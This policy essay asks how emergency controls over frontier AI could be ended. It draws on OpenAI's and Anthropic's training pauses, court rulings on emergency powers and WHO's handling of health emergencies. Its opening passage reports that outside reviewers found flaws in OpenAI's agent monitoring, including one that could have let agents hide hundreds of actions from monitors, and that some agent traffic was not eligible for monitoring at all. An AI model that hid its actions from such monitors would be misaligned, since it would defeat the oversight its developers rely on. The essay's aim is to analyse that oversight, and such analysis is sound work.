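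Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI, though the best-informed body, was therefore not monitoring everything its own agents did.

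OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. Their review had ended seven weeks before the October restart and covered the monitoring system as it stood in July, so it could not confirm that OpenAI was ready to resume.

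The terms of the review also limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The nonprofits could not disclose the redacted information on their own, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

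### Anthropic's delay and its changed pledge

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model, usually the first stage of building one, in January instead of November. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The delay was narrower than the halt in developing Anthropic's most advanced models described in some coverage of Sanders's speech.

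Anthropic may extend the delay to training its next model if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Training therefore depends on Anthropic being satisfied, and nobody outside the company could show that it had started too soon. A second measure is easier to check. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that newly trained frontier models will have to wait 14 days before they can help develop their successors.

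A body that judges whether it has met a condition can often rewrite the condition too. An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities, implied that the company would pause if it could not produce evidence that a model was safe. By 2025 the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

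Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks anyway, which Amodei considers substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic itself chose both to loosen its commitment in February and to raise its standards in November. Amodei does not think leaving such choices to companies is good enough for the industry. He wants a law that would let regulators block training or deployment when they find the risk unacceptable.

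### Judging one's own case

Under an old legal principle, nobody should judge their own case, however honest they are. Someone who badly wants to resume work will tend to read ambiguous evidence as reassuring, and a phrase like "more evidence of alignment" is vague enough to allow that.

One reply is to separate roles inside the organisation. Hastings-Woodhouse would have one team manage the risks and another estimate them, with internal auditors examining both. Staff who disagreed on safety grounds could take their case to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a surrogate speak for them. These measures would help reduce overconfidence and get bad news to the top, but they would do less about an interest that everyone in the organisation shares, such as its survival.

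The separation also has to be compulsory. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee.

Defenders of self-judgement can also point to published criteria, which let outsiders compare what a body promised with what it did. Anthropic changed its pledge despite having published it, but publication allowed journalists to report the change. Publication works best when the criterion is specific. OpenAI never said how much evidence it needed to resume, so nobody can check whether it had enough. If it had promised to resume only after a week of red-teaming without a successful escape, its staff and outside reviewers could have checked the records.

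Outside observers are the third safeguard. METR and Redwood found flaws that OpenAI then had to fix, and evaluators embedded in a company for longer could also check the fixes. The controlling body can still disagree with observers who only report, but it is no longer the sole judge if it needs their approval to proceed.

### From companies to governments

These cases are most relevant to a government that runs its own AI project. Like OpenAI, it would want to get back to work after a pause, so its most likely mistake would be resuming too early. It could set one standard without worrying that a domestic competitor would undercut it, but fear of a foreign rival could still push it to lower that standard.

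A government that had halted other people's work would face different incentives. The companies would bear most of the losses from waiting, while officials would take the blame if they lifted the halt and something went wrong. Officials might also keep finding new dangers that justified their powers. Such a government would be more likely to continue the emergency for too long. The company pauses provide almost no evidence about that, because they lasted only weeks and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't have to give up any authority to resume work, as a government would to end central control.

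The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic is a closer match, and it shows that officials can lift restrictions they imposed. But Anthropic and its customers had lost products they were already using, and the department was facing a lawsuit. Fewer people could show losses from a halt on systems not yet built, so officials would probably feel less pressure to end it.

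## The case for letting courts decide

A lawsuit may put pressure on officials who otherwise feel little pressure to end an emergency. The Commerce Department lifted its June order against Anthropic a week after a lawsuit was filed, though the public record does not show whether the suit influenced the decision. A law could go further and give judges the final say on whether a termination criterion has been met.

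Judges are probably the most neutral officials a country already has. In most democracies they keep their jobs whichever side wins, and they don't lose revenue if the emergency control continues or power if it ends. They hear both sides, so the government and the companies have to answer each other's evidence. They also have to give reasons, which a higher court can correct. Anyone the control harms can bring a case, so the government cannot stop the question from being raised.

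All this makes judges fair, but it doesn't mean they can tell when a danger has passed. They have faced that question, or one close to it, for about a century.

### A housing shortage in Washington

The best precedent for a court-enforced ending is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924). Washington was short of housing after the First World War, and in October 1919 Congress let a Rent Commission limit rents there as an emergency measure. The law was meant to last two years, but Congress extended it. In August 1922 the commission cut the rents at the Chastleton, an apartment house. The owners asked a court to block the order, arguing that the emergency was over.

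The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rent law in 1921. In a New York rent case that year, it assumed that the emergency existed because the legislature and the lower courts had found that it did. The justices were less deferential by 1924, when Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that a law that depends on an emergency may stop operating when the emergency ends, even if it was valid when passed. He added that judges should respect what Congress declares about the facts but need not ignore an obvious mistake. By then the government needed fewer workers in the city and builders had put up more housing. Holmes said that if the case had concerned only the present day, the Court would have had to hold that "the law has ceased to operate".

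But the commission had made its order in 1922, so the justices needed to know what conditions were like then. They sent the case back to a trial court to collect the evidence.

Under *Chastleton*, an emergency law can end without anyone repealing it. The justices could judge the emergency more easily because they worked in the city and a housing shortage is easy to see. They could not have judged the danger from a frontier model in the same way.

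The ruling also had an awkward side effect. In *Peck v. Fink*, a later dispute over another Washington property, the Rent Commission ruled on the rent in May 1924, less than two weeks after the *Chastleton* decision. The landlord declared the finding void because of *Chastleton* and told the tenant to leave for not paying the rent in the lease. If an emergency law can lapse by itself, the people it restrains will be tempted to decide that it has. A landlord who guesses wrong can give the tenant the home back, but by the time an AI company learns of its mistake, it may already have released a dangerous model. An AI law that relies on judges should therefore keep the control in force until a court rules that the emergency is over.

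### When a war is over

After the Second World War, the Supreme Court was more reluctant to find that an emergency had ended. Congress had kept wartime rent limits in the Housing and Rent Act of 1947, which capped increases at 15 per cent. The landlord in *Woods v. Miller* (1948), Cloyd Miller, demanded increases of 40 and 60 per cent, according to an Oxford University Press summary of the case. Quimbee's *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* reports that his company argued that Congress's war powers had ended when the president proclaimed the end of hostilities on 31 December 1946.

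All nine justices ruled against the company. They reasoned that the war had caused the housing shortage, so Congress could use its war powers to deal with the shortage after the fighting stopped. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but was uneasy about the reasoning. He warned that if war powers last as long as the effects of a war, they are as permanent as the war debt. He upheld the rent law because he thought the state of war was still more than a technicality, since American armies were abroad and there were no peace terms yet.

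Jackson's warning also applies to AI. Suppose a government takes control of frontier models because criminals are using them to attack power grids. Stolen models and published attack methods could circulate for decades afterwards. If any lingering effect justifies the control, the government could keep it indefinitely. A termination criterion should therefore name the particular danger that made central control necessary.

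Four months later the court decided *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948). The Alien Enemy Act of 1798 lets the president remove citizens of a hostile country during a "declared war". In January 1946 the attorney general ordered the removal of Kurt Ludecke, a German national whom he considered dangerous. Ludecke argued that this power had ended with the fighting.

Ludecke lost by five votes to four. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that the government could hardly deport people to Germany during the fighting, so a power that ended with the ceasefire would be almost useless. The Court called ending a war "a political act", done by treaty, law or presidential proclamation, and neither Congress nor the president had taken that step. The majority left open whether judges could ever find that a war had ended in fact while the government kept it formally in effect. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Ludecke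 v. Watkins* notes that some dissenters feared the ruling denied people due process. In *United States ex rel. Bejeuhr v. Shaughnessy* (1949), an appeals court followed the Supreme Court majority and treated the end of the war as a political question that judges could not review. Congress did not formally end the war with Germany until October 1951, more than six years after the German surrender.

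*Chastleton* and *Ludecke* can both be right, because the two laws depended on different things. The rent law required a housing shortage, a fact that a court can investigate. The deportation law required a declared war, a legal status that politicians create and end by announcement. If an AI law says that control lasts "while the declared emergency remains in force", a court will probably look only for an announcement that the emergency is over. If the law says that control lasts only while models have a specified dangerous ability, judges can examine whether models still have it.

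### Rejecting the measure but accepting the emergency

Judges are often more willing to challenge what a government does in an emergency than its claim that there is one. The British example is the Belmarsh case of December 2004. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if they could not deport them. To do this, the government had to suspend part of the European Convention on Human Rights, which it may do only in a war or other emergency "threatening the life of the nation".

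Eight of the nine judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the detentions. But most of them accepted the government's claim that there was an emergency, some with misgivings. Lord Bingham thought that assessing the threat to the nation called for a political judgement, to which courts should give great weight. Only Lord Hoffmann firmly rejected the claim, because he thought terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation.

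The judges ruled against the detentions mainly because the law applied only to foreigners, although some British citizens posed the same kind of threat. The law also let the foreign suspects go free if they left for another country, which made little sense if they were too dangerous to release. The judges could see both flaws without estimating the likelihood of an attack. A court could find similar flaws in an AI control, for instance if a government banned one company's model and allowed a rival's with the same abilities, though the government could fix this by banning both.

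The European Court of Human Rights defers to governments even more. Its doctrine of the margin of appreciation gives national authorities wide latitude to decide whether an emergency exists, because they are closer to events than international judges are. When the Belmarsh detainees' case reached it in 2009, the court agreed with the House of Lords on both the emergency and the detentions. It also observed that its case law had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary. This latitude has limits. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the court did, rejected the claim of emergency that Greece's military rulers had made after their coup. But few governments make such a weak claim, and an international court overseeing an AI treaty would probably be just as wary of contradicting states about their own security.

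The most prominent recent American case fits the same pattern. President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs. They ruled only on the power Trump had used, not on whether either emergency was real. The government had argued that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency at all. In a part of the opinion that only two colleagues joined, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies under the act are still in effect. The first dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, more than four decades ago.

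Winning this kind of case may not end the emergency. Trump had also declared an emergency over Cuba and threatened tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. After the ruling he dropped the tariffs but kept the emergency, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. An AI company might likewise persuade a court that the president had used the wrong statute to take over its computers, but he could then try another statute while the emergency continued.

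### Laws that let judges question the emergency

Some countries explicitly let courts decide the question that the American justices avoided. Section 37 of South Africa's constitution lets any competent court decide whether a declaration of a state of emergency, or any extension of it, is valid. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60 per cent of the Assembly.

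The power to rule on extensions is especially useful because each extension lets judges check again whether the conditions for an emergency still hold. But governments can avoid strict emergency rules by acting under a different law. During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister renew it month by month without a vote. It lasted just over two years. An AI law with strict rules for ending an emergency would need to stop officials from imposing the same controls under a looser law.

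The most detailed recent ruling concerns Canada's Emergencies Act. In February 2022 truck drivers and others protesting against pandemic rules occupied central Ottawa and blocked border crossings. The government declared a public order emergency on 14 February, prohibited some public assemblies and ordered banks to freeze certain people's accounts. It revoked the declaration nine days later. A judge found in 2024 that the declaration had been unlawful, and the Federal Court of Appeal agreed in January 2026 (*2026 FCA 6*).

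Under the act, ministers must believe "on reasonable grounds" that an emergency exists and that it arises from threats to Canada's security. The act takes its definition of such threats from the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), and the relevant part requires serious violence or the threat of it. The government relied heavily on economic damage, which the judges said did not count. They found little hard evidence of serious violence, apart from a weapons cache police had seized at the border town of Coutts.

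Canadian judges could rule on this because Parliament had deliberately let them. Under the previous law, the War Measures Act, the government's proclamation was conclusive evidence that an emergency existed, so courts could not question it. The first draft of the new act would have let ministers declare an emergency if they were "of the opinion" that one existed. Parliament replaced such wording with "reasonable grounds" in about 20 places so that people could challenge the decision in court. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that the government's argument for deference might well have succeeded if Parliament had not defined a public order emergency.

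The Canadian courts asked whether ministers had adequate grounds for thinking the country was in danger, not whether it really was. CSIS had advised that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a threat. Ministers were free to disagree, but a memorandum to the prime minister promised a more detailed threat assessment that nobody wrote. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary whose author assisted lawyers for one of the challengers, stresses that the judges counted the missing assessment against the government.

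Other competent people disagreed. The Attorney General of Canada's *Memorandum of Argument* (2026) emphasizes that a public inquiry concluded the government had met the legal threshold. Even the judge who first ruled against the government wrote that he might have supported the declaration had he been in the room at the time. The Supreme Court of Canada, which agreed in October 2026 to hear an appeal, will make the final decision. Written arguments will continue into May 2027, according to the court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

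Colombia's Constitutional Court automatically reviews every decree that declares an economic or social emergency, so nobody has to sue. President Gustavo Petro issued one on 22 December 2025 and gave eight reasons, including the cost of obeying court rulings on health care. In *Análisis decreto de emergencia económica*, a study published by the mining industry's association, Mejía (2026) argued that all eight were predictable, long-standing problems that ordinary budget policy should solve. The finance ministry replied that an old problem can become an emergency if it suddenly gets worse (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2026).

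The Corte Constitucional de Colombia suspended the decree on 29 January and struck it down on 9 April in *Sentencia C-075 de 2026* (2026), finding that seven of the eight facts were neither new nor unforeseeable. Six days later it also struck down a tax decree that Petro had issued under the emergency. In June, however, it upheld most of a second emergency declaration, according to its *Comunicado 22* (2026).

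Colombia's test would work badly for AI because a government might have to show that the disaster was unforeseeable, and researchers have warned about dangerous AI for years. An AI law could adopt Colombia's automatic review without that requirement.

The Canadian and Colombian courts ruled on whether an emergency existed, but only to decide whether the government should have declared it. Of these cases, only *Chastleton* comes close to finding that a real emergency had since ended, and even there the justices wanted more evidence. Ending central control of AI would require such a finding, which is harder to reach. A challenger can defeat a new declaration by showing that the government lacks evidence of danger, but in an AI emergency the government may have had excellent evidence at the start and little information since.

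### Judging AI without being an expert

Suppose a law lets a government halt frontier AI only while it has reasonable grounds to believe that new models could help people cause mass casualties. After three years, a company asks a court to end the halt. The company's experts and the government's experts disagree in their testimony about whether the models are safe, and the judge cannot tell who is right.

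The judge could appoint experts who work for neither side, as American federal judges may do. In the 1990s Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the evidence. About two years later they reported that it did not show that the implants caused disease. But experts on a halted technology would have much less to study than Pointer's experts, who could draw on studies of women who already had implants. The AI experts might disagree with each other as AI researchers do, and leave the judge to choose between them.

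A more modest approach is for courts to review the government's reasons, as the Canadian courts did. A judge can check whether officials ran the tests that the law requires, used current models and answered the strongest evidence against their position. This takes much less technical skill than estimating the risk. For example, a judge can notice that a promised threat assessment does not exist without knowing anything about machine learning.

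This approach would catch a government that renewed its powers out of habit, but not one that kept good records and had poor judgement. A government that lost in court might also renew the control with better written reasons. Judges can review reasons properly only if the law is specific. They would struggle to apply Barnett and Scher's "justified confidence", but could easily rule on whether Sanders's proposed department had filled its posts and published its rules.

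### Evidence that the company cannot see

Some of the government's evidence would be secret, such as intelligence about a foreign attack or instructions for making a model produce a weapon design. British courts handle secret evidence with closed hearings and special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers representing the person excluded from the room. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that the Belmarsh detainees must still learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions.

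Once special advocates have seen the secret material, they generally cannot discuss it with the people they represent. This would be a serious handicap in an AI case, because the company's engineers may be the only people who can spot a mistake in the government's account of their model. Giving the advocate an independent engineer with the same security clearance would help, though that engineer would probably know the model less well than its makers do.

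### Slow courts and fast technology

The Canadian appeal court ruled almost four years after an emergency that had lasted nine days. Law360 Canada's *Scope of cabinet statutory discretion* notes that the court heard the case even though the measures had ended long before. American federal courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, unless the dispute is likely to recur and too short for a court to decide in time. Commerce's order against Anthropic lasted eighteen days, so a similar order could easily end before any court ruled on it.

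Delay matters less for a halt that lasts years, and a law could set a deadline for the ruling. The harder problem is what happens before the court rules. The Colombian court suspended the emergency decree after 38 days, but by then the government had collected more than a trillion pesos, according to CIJUF's *Corte Constitucional declara inexequible Decreto 1390 de 2025* (2026). Some Colombians thought even this was too hasty. Two judges dissented from the suspension (Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Comunicado 01*, 2026), and a commentator in Sur's *El ocaso del principio de legalidad* called it arbitrary.

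Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are on the internet, so a court should be slow to allow anything irreversible while a case about AI is pending. For example, it could let a company resume research inside a secure facility but keep the ban on release until the final judgment.

### Who may bring the case

Courts normally hear only people with standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. The Canadian courts turned away some of the protesters' cases for lack of standing. In American federal courts, a plaintiff must usually show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a fear that everyone shares is rarely enough.

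A company that has lost money because of a halt would have little trouble meeting this test. Someone who thinks the government is ending the halt too soon would have much more trouble, because the feared catastrophe has not happened and would affect everyone. Even impartial judges can rule only on cases that someone is allowed to bring, so courts would hear many more complaints about false continuation than about false endings, although a false ending could be the worse mistake.

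Legislators could fix this by requiring the government to get a court's permission both to renew the control and to end it. They could also fund an independent advocate to oppose the government each time, arguing for the companies when officials wanted to continue the control and for the public's safety when officials wanted to end it. The court could then block a premature ending, provided the government obeyed.

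## The case for an expert panel: how the World Health Organization ends emergencies

A court deciding whether frontier AI is still dangerous would rely heavily on expert witnesses. A law could instead let experts decide the question themselves or advise an official who makes the decision.

Experts know what to ask when a company claims that its models can no longer help anyone build a weapon. AI researchers will want to know what the testers tried, how long they spent, and whether the models could have hidden the ability. A judge has to rely on one side's lawyers to raise these questions. A panel can also meet every few months without waiting for anyone to sue, and can follow the same danger for years. If its members come from many countries, rival governments may trust it more than they trust each other's officials or courts.

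Panels can also give powerful countries bad news. In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), a regional branch of the World Health Organization (WHO), announced that measles was endemic again in the United States, which had been considered free of it for 26 years. Epidemiologists recommended the change in status at a closed meeting in Washington, and PAHO's director made the final decision, according to The Irish Times' *US loses measles elimination status amid worst outbreak in 26 years* (2026).

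WHO divides the work in the same way when it declares and ends international health emergencies. It has done both several times and published its reasons, so its record is probably the best evidence on how a panel handles the decision to end an emergency.

### How an emergency begins

WHO acts under the *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), which bind almost every country. The regulations define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries' health through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

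The usual procedure has five steps.

1. A country that finds a possible emergency on its territory notifies WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.
2. WHO's director-general consults that country. If they cannot agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the process continues anyway, so the country has no veto.
3. The director-general convenes an Emergency Committee and chooses its members from a roster of experts. An affected country should nominate at least one of them.
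4. The committee gives its views, and the director-general makes the final decision.
5. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. These expire after three months unless he extends them, for up to three months at a time.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the current director-general, changed the order in May 2026, when a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applies the definition one part at a time. The outbreak was extraordinary, with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one province and signs that the true number was much larger. It threatened other countries because two people had fallen ill in Uganda after travelling from Congo. Tracking and containing it also required an international response.

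Tedros consulted both governments and declared the emergency on 17 May. He said in a briefing that this was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

### What the rules say about the end

The 2005 text gives much less detail about ending an emergency. The director-general consults the affected country, asks the committee for its views and decides whether the emergency "has ended". The affected country may propose an ending and argue for it before the committee, but the text doesn't specify what the country would have to show.

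WHO's member states amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. Under one amendment, printed in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), an emergency ends "because it no longer meets the relevant definition in Article 1". The director-general must also consider the affected country's information, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence and the risks to health, travel and trade.

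This states explicitly what the old text implied, but it adds no separate test for ending an emergency. An emergency ends when any of the three parts of the definition used to declare it is no longer true. That definition sets no threshold for cases or deaths. WHO declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, but that rule doesn't determine when the international emergency ends.

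The definition also allows an emergency to end while the danger remains. A disease can keep killing people after it has stopped being extraordinary, or after countries have learned to manage it without a coordinated response.

Most of the other amendments concern how WHO and its members respond to emergencies. They create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease must be doing, or be likely to do, each of three things: spread widely, overwhelm health systems, and cause serious social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action across whole governments and societies. On one reading, WHO could end a pandemic emergency while keeping the ordinary emergency in force, which would lower the alert by one level. WHO must also work to remove barriers to medicines and vaccines, though *Equity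 and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a South Centre research paper, finds that it has limited authority to do so.

In its resolution *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Assembly also asked WHO to develop a risk assessment approach for determining emergencies. That might eventually make the definition more precise, including when WHO uses it to decide whether an emergency is over.

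### Advice that expires and emergencies that don't

The three-month limit applies to the director-general's temporary recommendations, not to the emergency itself, so it does not keep an emergency from dragging on. If he did nothing, the recommendations would lapse and the emergency would formally continue.

Temporary recommendations also may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly (the annual meeting of WHO's members) after the emergency began. WHO declared the polio emergency on 5 May 2014, so on a literal reading its recommendations should have ended in 2015, but WHO was still extending them in 2026. It may treat each renewed finding of an emergency as a new determination that resets the limit, in which case it can extend recommendations for as long as it keeps finding an emergency.

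The deadlines make the committee meet regularly, so it has repeated chances to recommend ending an emergency. It has used those chances very differently for different diseases.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Committee meetings | Main reasons for ending or continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 15 | Fewer deaths and hospital admissions, high immunity |
| Mpox, first | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 5 | Steady progress in controlling outbreaks |
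| Mpox, second | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 5 | Sustained declines in cases and deaths |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force in August 2026 | 45 by May 2026 | Continuing spread in Pakistan and Afghanistan |

### Covid-19: over, but still a high risk

At its fourteenth meeting, on 27 January 2023, the Covid-19 committee thought the pandemic was probably at a transition point but advised keeping the emergency in place, according to WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2023). More than 170,000 people had died in the previous eight weeks, and the virus could still produce variants with unpredictable effects. Countries were also doing less testing and genetic sequencing, so a new variant would be harder to spot.

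Some of the committee's concerns were about the effects of ending the declaration rather than the virus itself. Members discussed whether the world would stop paying attention to Covid-19 without it. They also asked WHO to find out how ending it would affect the approval of vaccines, tests and treatments. When an emergency lasts for years, other arrangements come to depend on it, and these can become reasons for continuing it.

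On 4 May the committee met again and advised Tedros to end the emergency, which he did the next day. WHO (2023) cited falling deaths, fewer admissions to hospital and intensive care, and high immunity in the population. The committee acknowledged that the virus might still evolve dangerously.

WHO still rated the global risk as "high", according to VaccineNation's *COVID-19 established and ongoing but no longer PHEIC* (2023). On the day WHO ended the emergency, Tedros said that Covid-19 had killed someone every three minutes in the previous week, which is more than 3,000 people. The ending would have been false if the test had been whether the danger had passed, but the Regulations allowed WHO to say consistently that Covid-19 was still dangerous and had become "an established and ongoing health issue", in the words of PAHO's *COVID-19 no longer constitutes public health emergency* (2023).

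The figures clearly improved between January and May. But the committee never published a level of deaths or immunity at which it would recommend ending the emergency, so nobody outside the committee could have worked out in January how far away the end was. Its members may not have known either. According to WHO's statement, their position had been "evolving over the last several months".

### Mpox: over, then back again

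Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, has been an international emergency twice. Tedros declared the first in July 2022, although the committee was divided. In May 2023 the committee advised ending it and he agreed. In *WHO declares end to mpox public health emergency*, CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported steady progress in controlling outbreaks but said countries were preparing for a possible rise in cases as summer events resumed.

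Fifteen months later WHO declared a new emergency, after mpox surged in Congo and neighbouring countries. A different strain drove much of the second emergency, so it doesn't prove that ending the first was a mistake. But it does show that a ruling to end an emergency can be narrow, because the committee had judged only the existing outbreak and could not rule out that a related virus would cause another.

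The second mpox emergency lasted just over a year. The committee met five times, first on the day of the declaration, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. In June 2025 its members unanimously advised that the upsurge was still an emergency, according to WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025). Three months later they advised that it no longer was. In his briefing (WHO, 2025), Tedros cited sustained declines in cases and deaths. Travel-related cases outside Africa had also led to very little further spread, according to CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency*.

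Two panels can reach different conclusions from similar evidence. *WHO Ends International Emergency Declaration for Mpox* (Fletcher, 2025) reports that the African Union's health agency, which had declared its own mpox emergency in August 2024, kept it in force after WHO ended the international one. Both decisions could be right, because a disease might have stopped threatening the world while still threatening Africa. But if an AI treaty and a national law each had its own panel, developers might face an emergency that was over under one and continuing under the other.

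### Polio: twelve years and counting

The polio emergency has lasted longer than any other. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that the committee was to reassess it every three months. By May 2026 the committee had met 45 times. At its 44th meeting, it unanimously concluded that polio remained an emergency (WHO, 2026). It was unanimous again in the summer, and Tedros extended the recommendations from 21 August, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026).

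By then the world had recorded four cases of wild polio in 2026, three in Afghanistan and one in Pakistan. The count understates the spread because most infected people never become paralysed. In Pakistan, 57 sewage and other environmental samples had tested positive, and vaccinators could not reach about 250,000 children in one part of the country, mainly because of insecurity. The committee warned against treating the fall in cases as proof that the vaccination programme was good enough to eradicate the disease.

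That is sensible advice for a campaign to eradicate polio, because the virus could spread back into countries that have got rid of it. But the definition of an emergency doesn't mention eradication. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) says the members reviewed the evidence in the context of targets to stop endemic wild polio in 2026 and outbreaks of one vaccine-derived strain by 2028. If they are waiting for polio to disappear, they are applying a much stricter test than the one used for Covid-19.

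It is also hard to see how a situation can remain "extraordinary" for twelve years. The committee might answer that being so close to eradicating a disease is extraordinary. The word is vague enough to allow that reading, and nobody can overrule WHO's interpretation.

### Why ending an emergency costs WHO little

Tedros ended the Covid-19 emergency and both mpox emergencies without an obvious struggle, partly because WHO had little power to give up. Declaring an emergency doesn't let WHO close a border, take over a laboratory or fine a government. Its recommendations can be influential (Pakistan faces travel restrictions because of them), but national governments have to carry them out.

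A declaration attracts attention and money. According to Bernama's *WHO* (2026), WHO said it declared the Ebola emergency partly to mobilise international support. Within days, Tedros released a further $3.4 million from a contingency fund. Anews' *WHO says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains public health emergency* (2026) reported that on 18 November, when the outbreak had passed 11,300 cases and 5,500 deaths, he kept the emergency in force and appealed for more resources. With 400 to 500 new infections a week, he had reason enough to continue without a financial motive. The temptation to prolong an emergency for money would be greater near the end of an outbreak, when donors were losing interest and the evidence for and against continuing was more evenly balanced.

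The polio emergency has a clearer conflict of interest. Tedros decides whether it continues and sits on the board that oversees the eradication campaign. That board approved a budget of $786 million for 2026, according to the minutes in GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025). Ending the emergency could make it harder for the campaign to raise money. But the campaign began in 1988, long before the emergency, and the same minutes refer to a budget reduction, so the declaration doesn't guarantee funding. No available evidence shows that money has determined whether the emergency continues.

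### What would work for AI

Regular reviews with published reasons would work well for AI emergencies. If a panel had to meet every three months and explain its conclusion, the government could not keep control of frontier AI simply because nobody had raised the question. The reviews would be a weaker check on a panel that sincerely wanted the control to continue, as the polio committee has wanted its emergency to continue for twelve years. The WHO rule that lets an affected country propose ending an emergency would also be useful. An AI law could give companies and foreign governments the same right, and give people who fear an early ending an equal right to argue against it.

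Tedros declared the first mpox emergency when the committee's members were divided and the Ebola emergency before they had met, but he followed their advice when he ended the Covid-19 and mpox emergencies. An AI law could make this practice a rule by letting one official impose control immediately but requiring a panel's agreement to end it. That would help prevent control from ending too early. To keep it from lasting too long, the panel would also need the power to end it against the official's wishes.

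WHO also keeps watching a disease after the emergency ends. The Regulations allow it to issue temporary recommendations after that point, to prevent the disease from returning or to detect its return quickly. After ending the Covid-19 emergency, Tedros planned a separate committee to advise on long-term management of the disease. A government could similarly give up its monopoly on frontier AI but still require companies to report serious incidents and large training runs.

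WHO's way of using experts would be much riskier in an AI emergency. The director-general picks the committee's members and may reject their advice. That is tolerable when he has little to lose by ending an emergency, but the head of a government AI project might lose thousands of staff, an enormous supply of chips and a national monopoly. If that person chose the panel, its advice might only make a self-interested decision look scientific. A panel chosen by someone outside the controlling body would at least expose a disagreement, but the controlling body could still ignore its advice. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, for example, assesses evidence but cannot decide when any control should end.

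Disease experts also have better evidence than experts on a halted technology would. Hospitals count deaths and admissions whether or not WHO has declared an emergency, so the Covid-19 committee could observe the danger declining.

WHO can also recover from ending an emergency too soon, which an AI panel might not be able to do. After mpox returned, Tedros declared a second emergency and issued new advice, but declaring a second AI emergency could not recall a dangerous model's weights once they had been released.

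A broad definition lets a panel respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee. But WHO used the same definition to end the Covid-19 emergency when the disease was killing more than 3,000 people a week, and to continue the polio emergency after most of a year with only four recorded wild cases. Each decision is defensible, yet nobody could have predicted both from the definition. An AI law with equally broad wording would leave almost everything to the people on the panel. Legislators who wanted less discretion would have to list in advance the specific things to check.

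## The case for certified milestones: nuclear inspections, Iraq and the Iran deal

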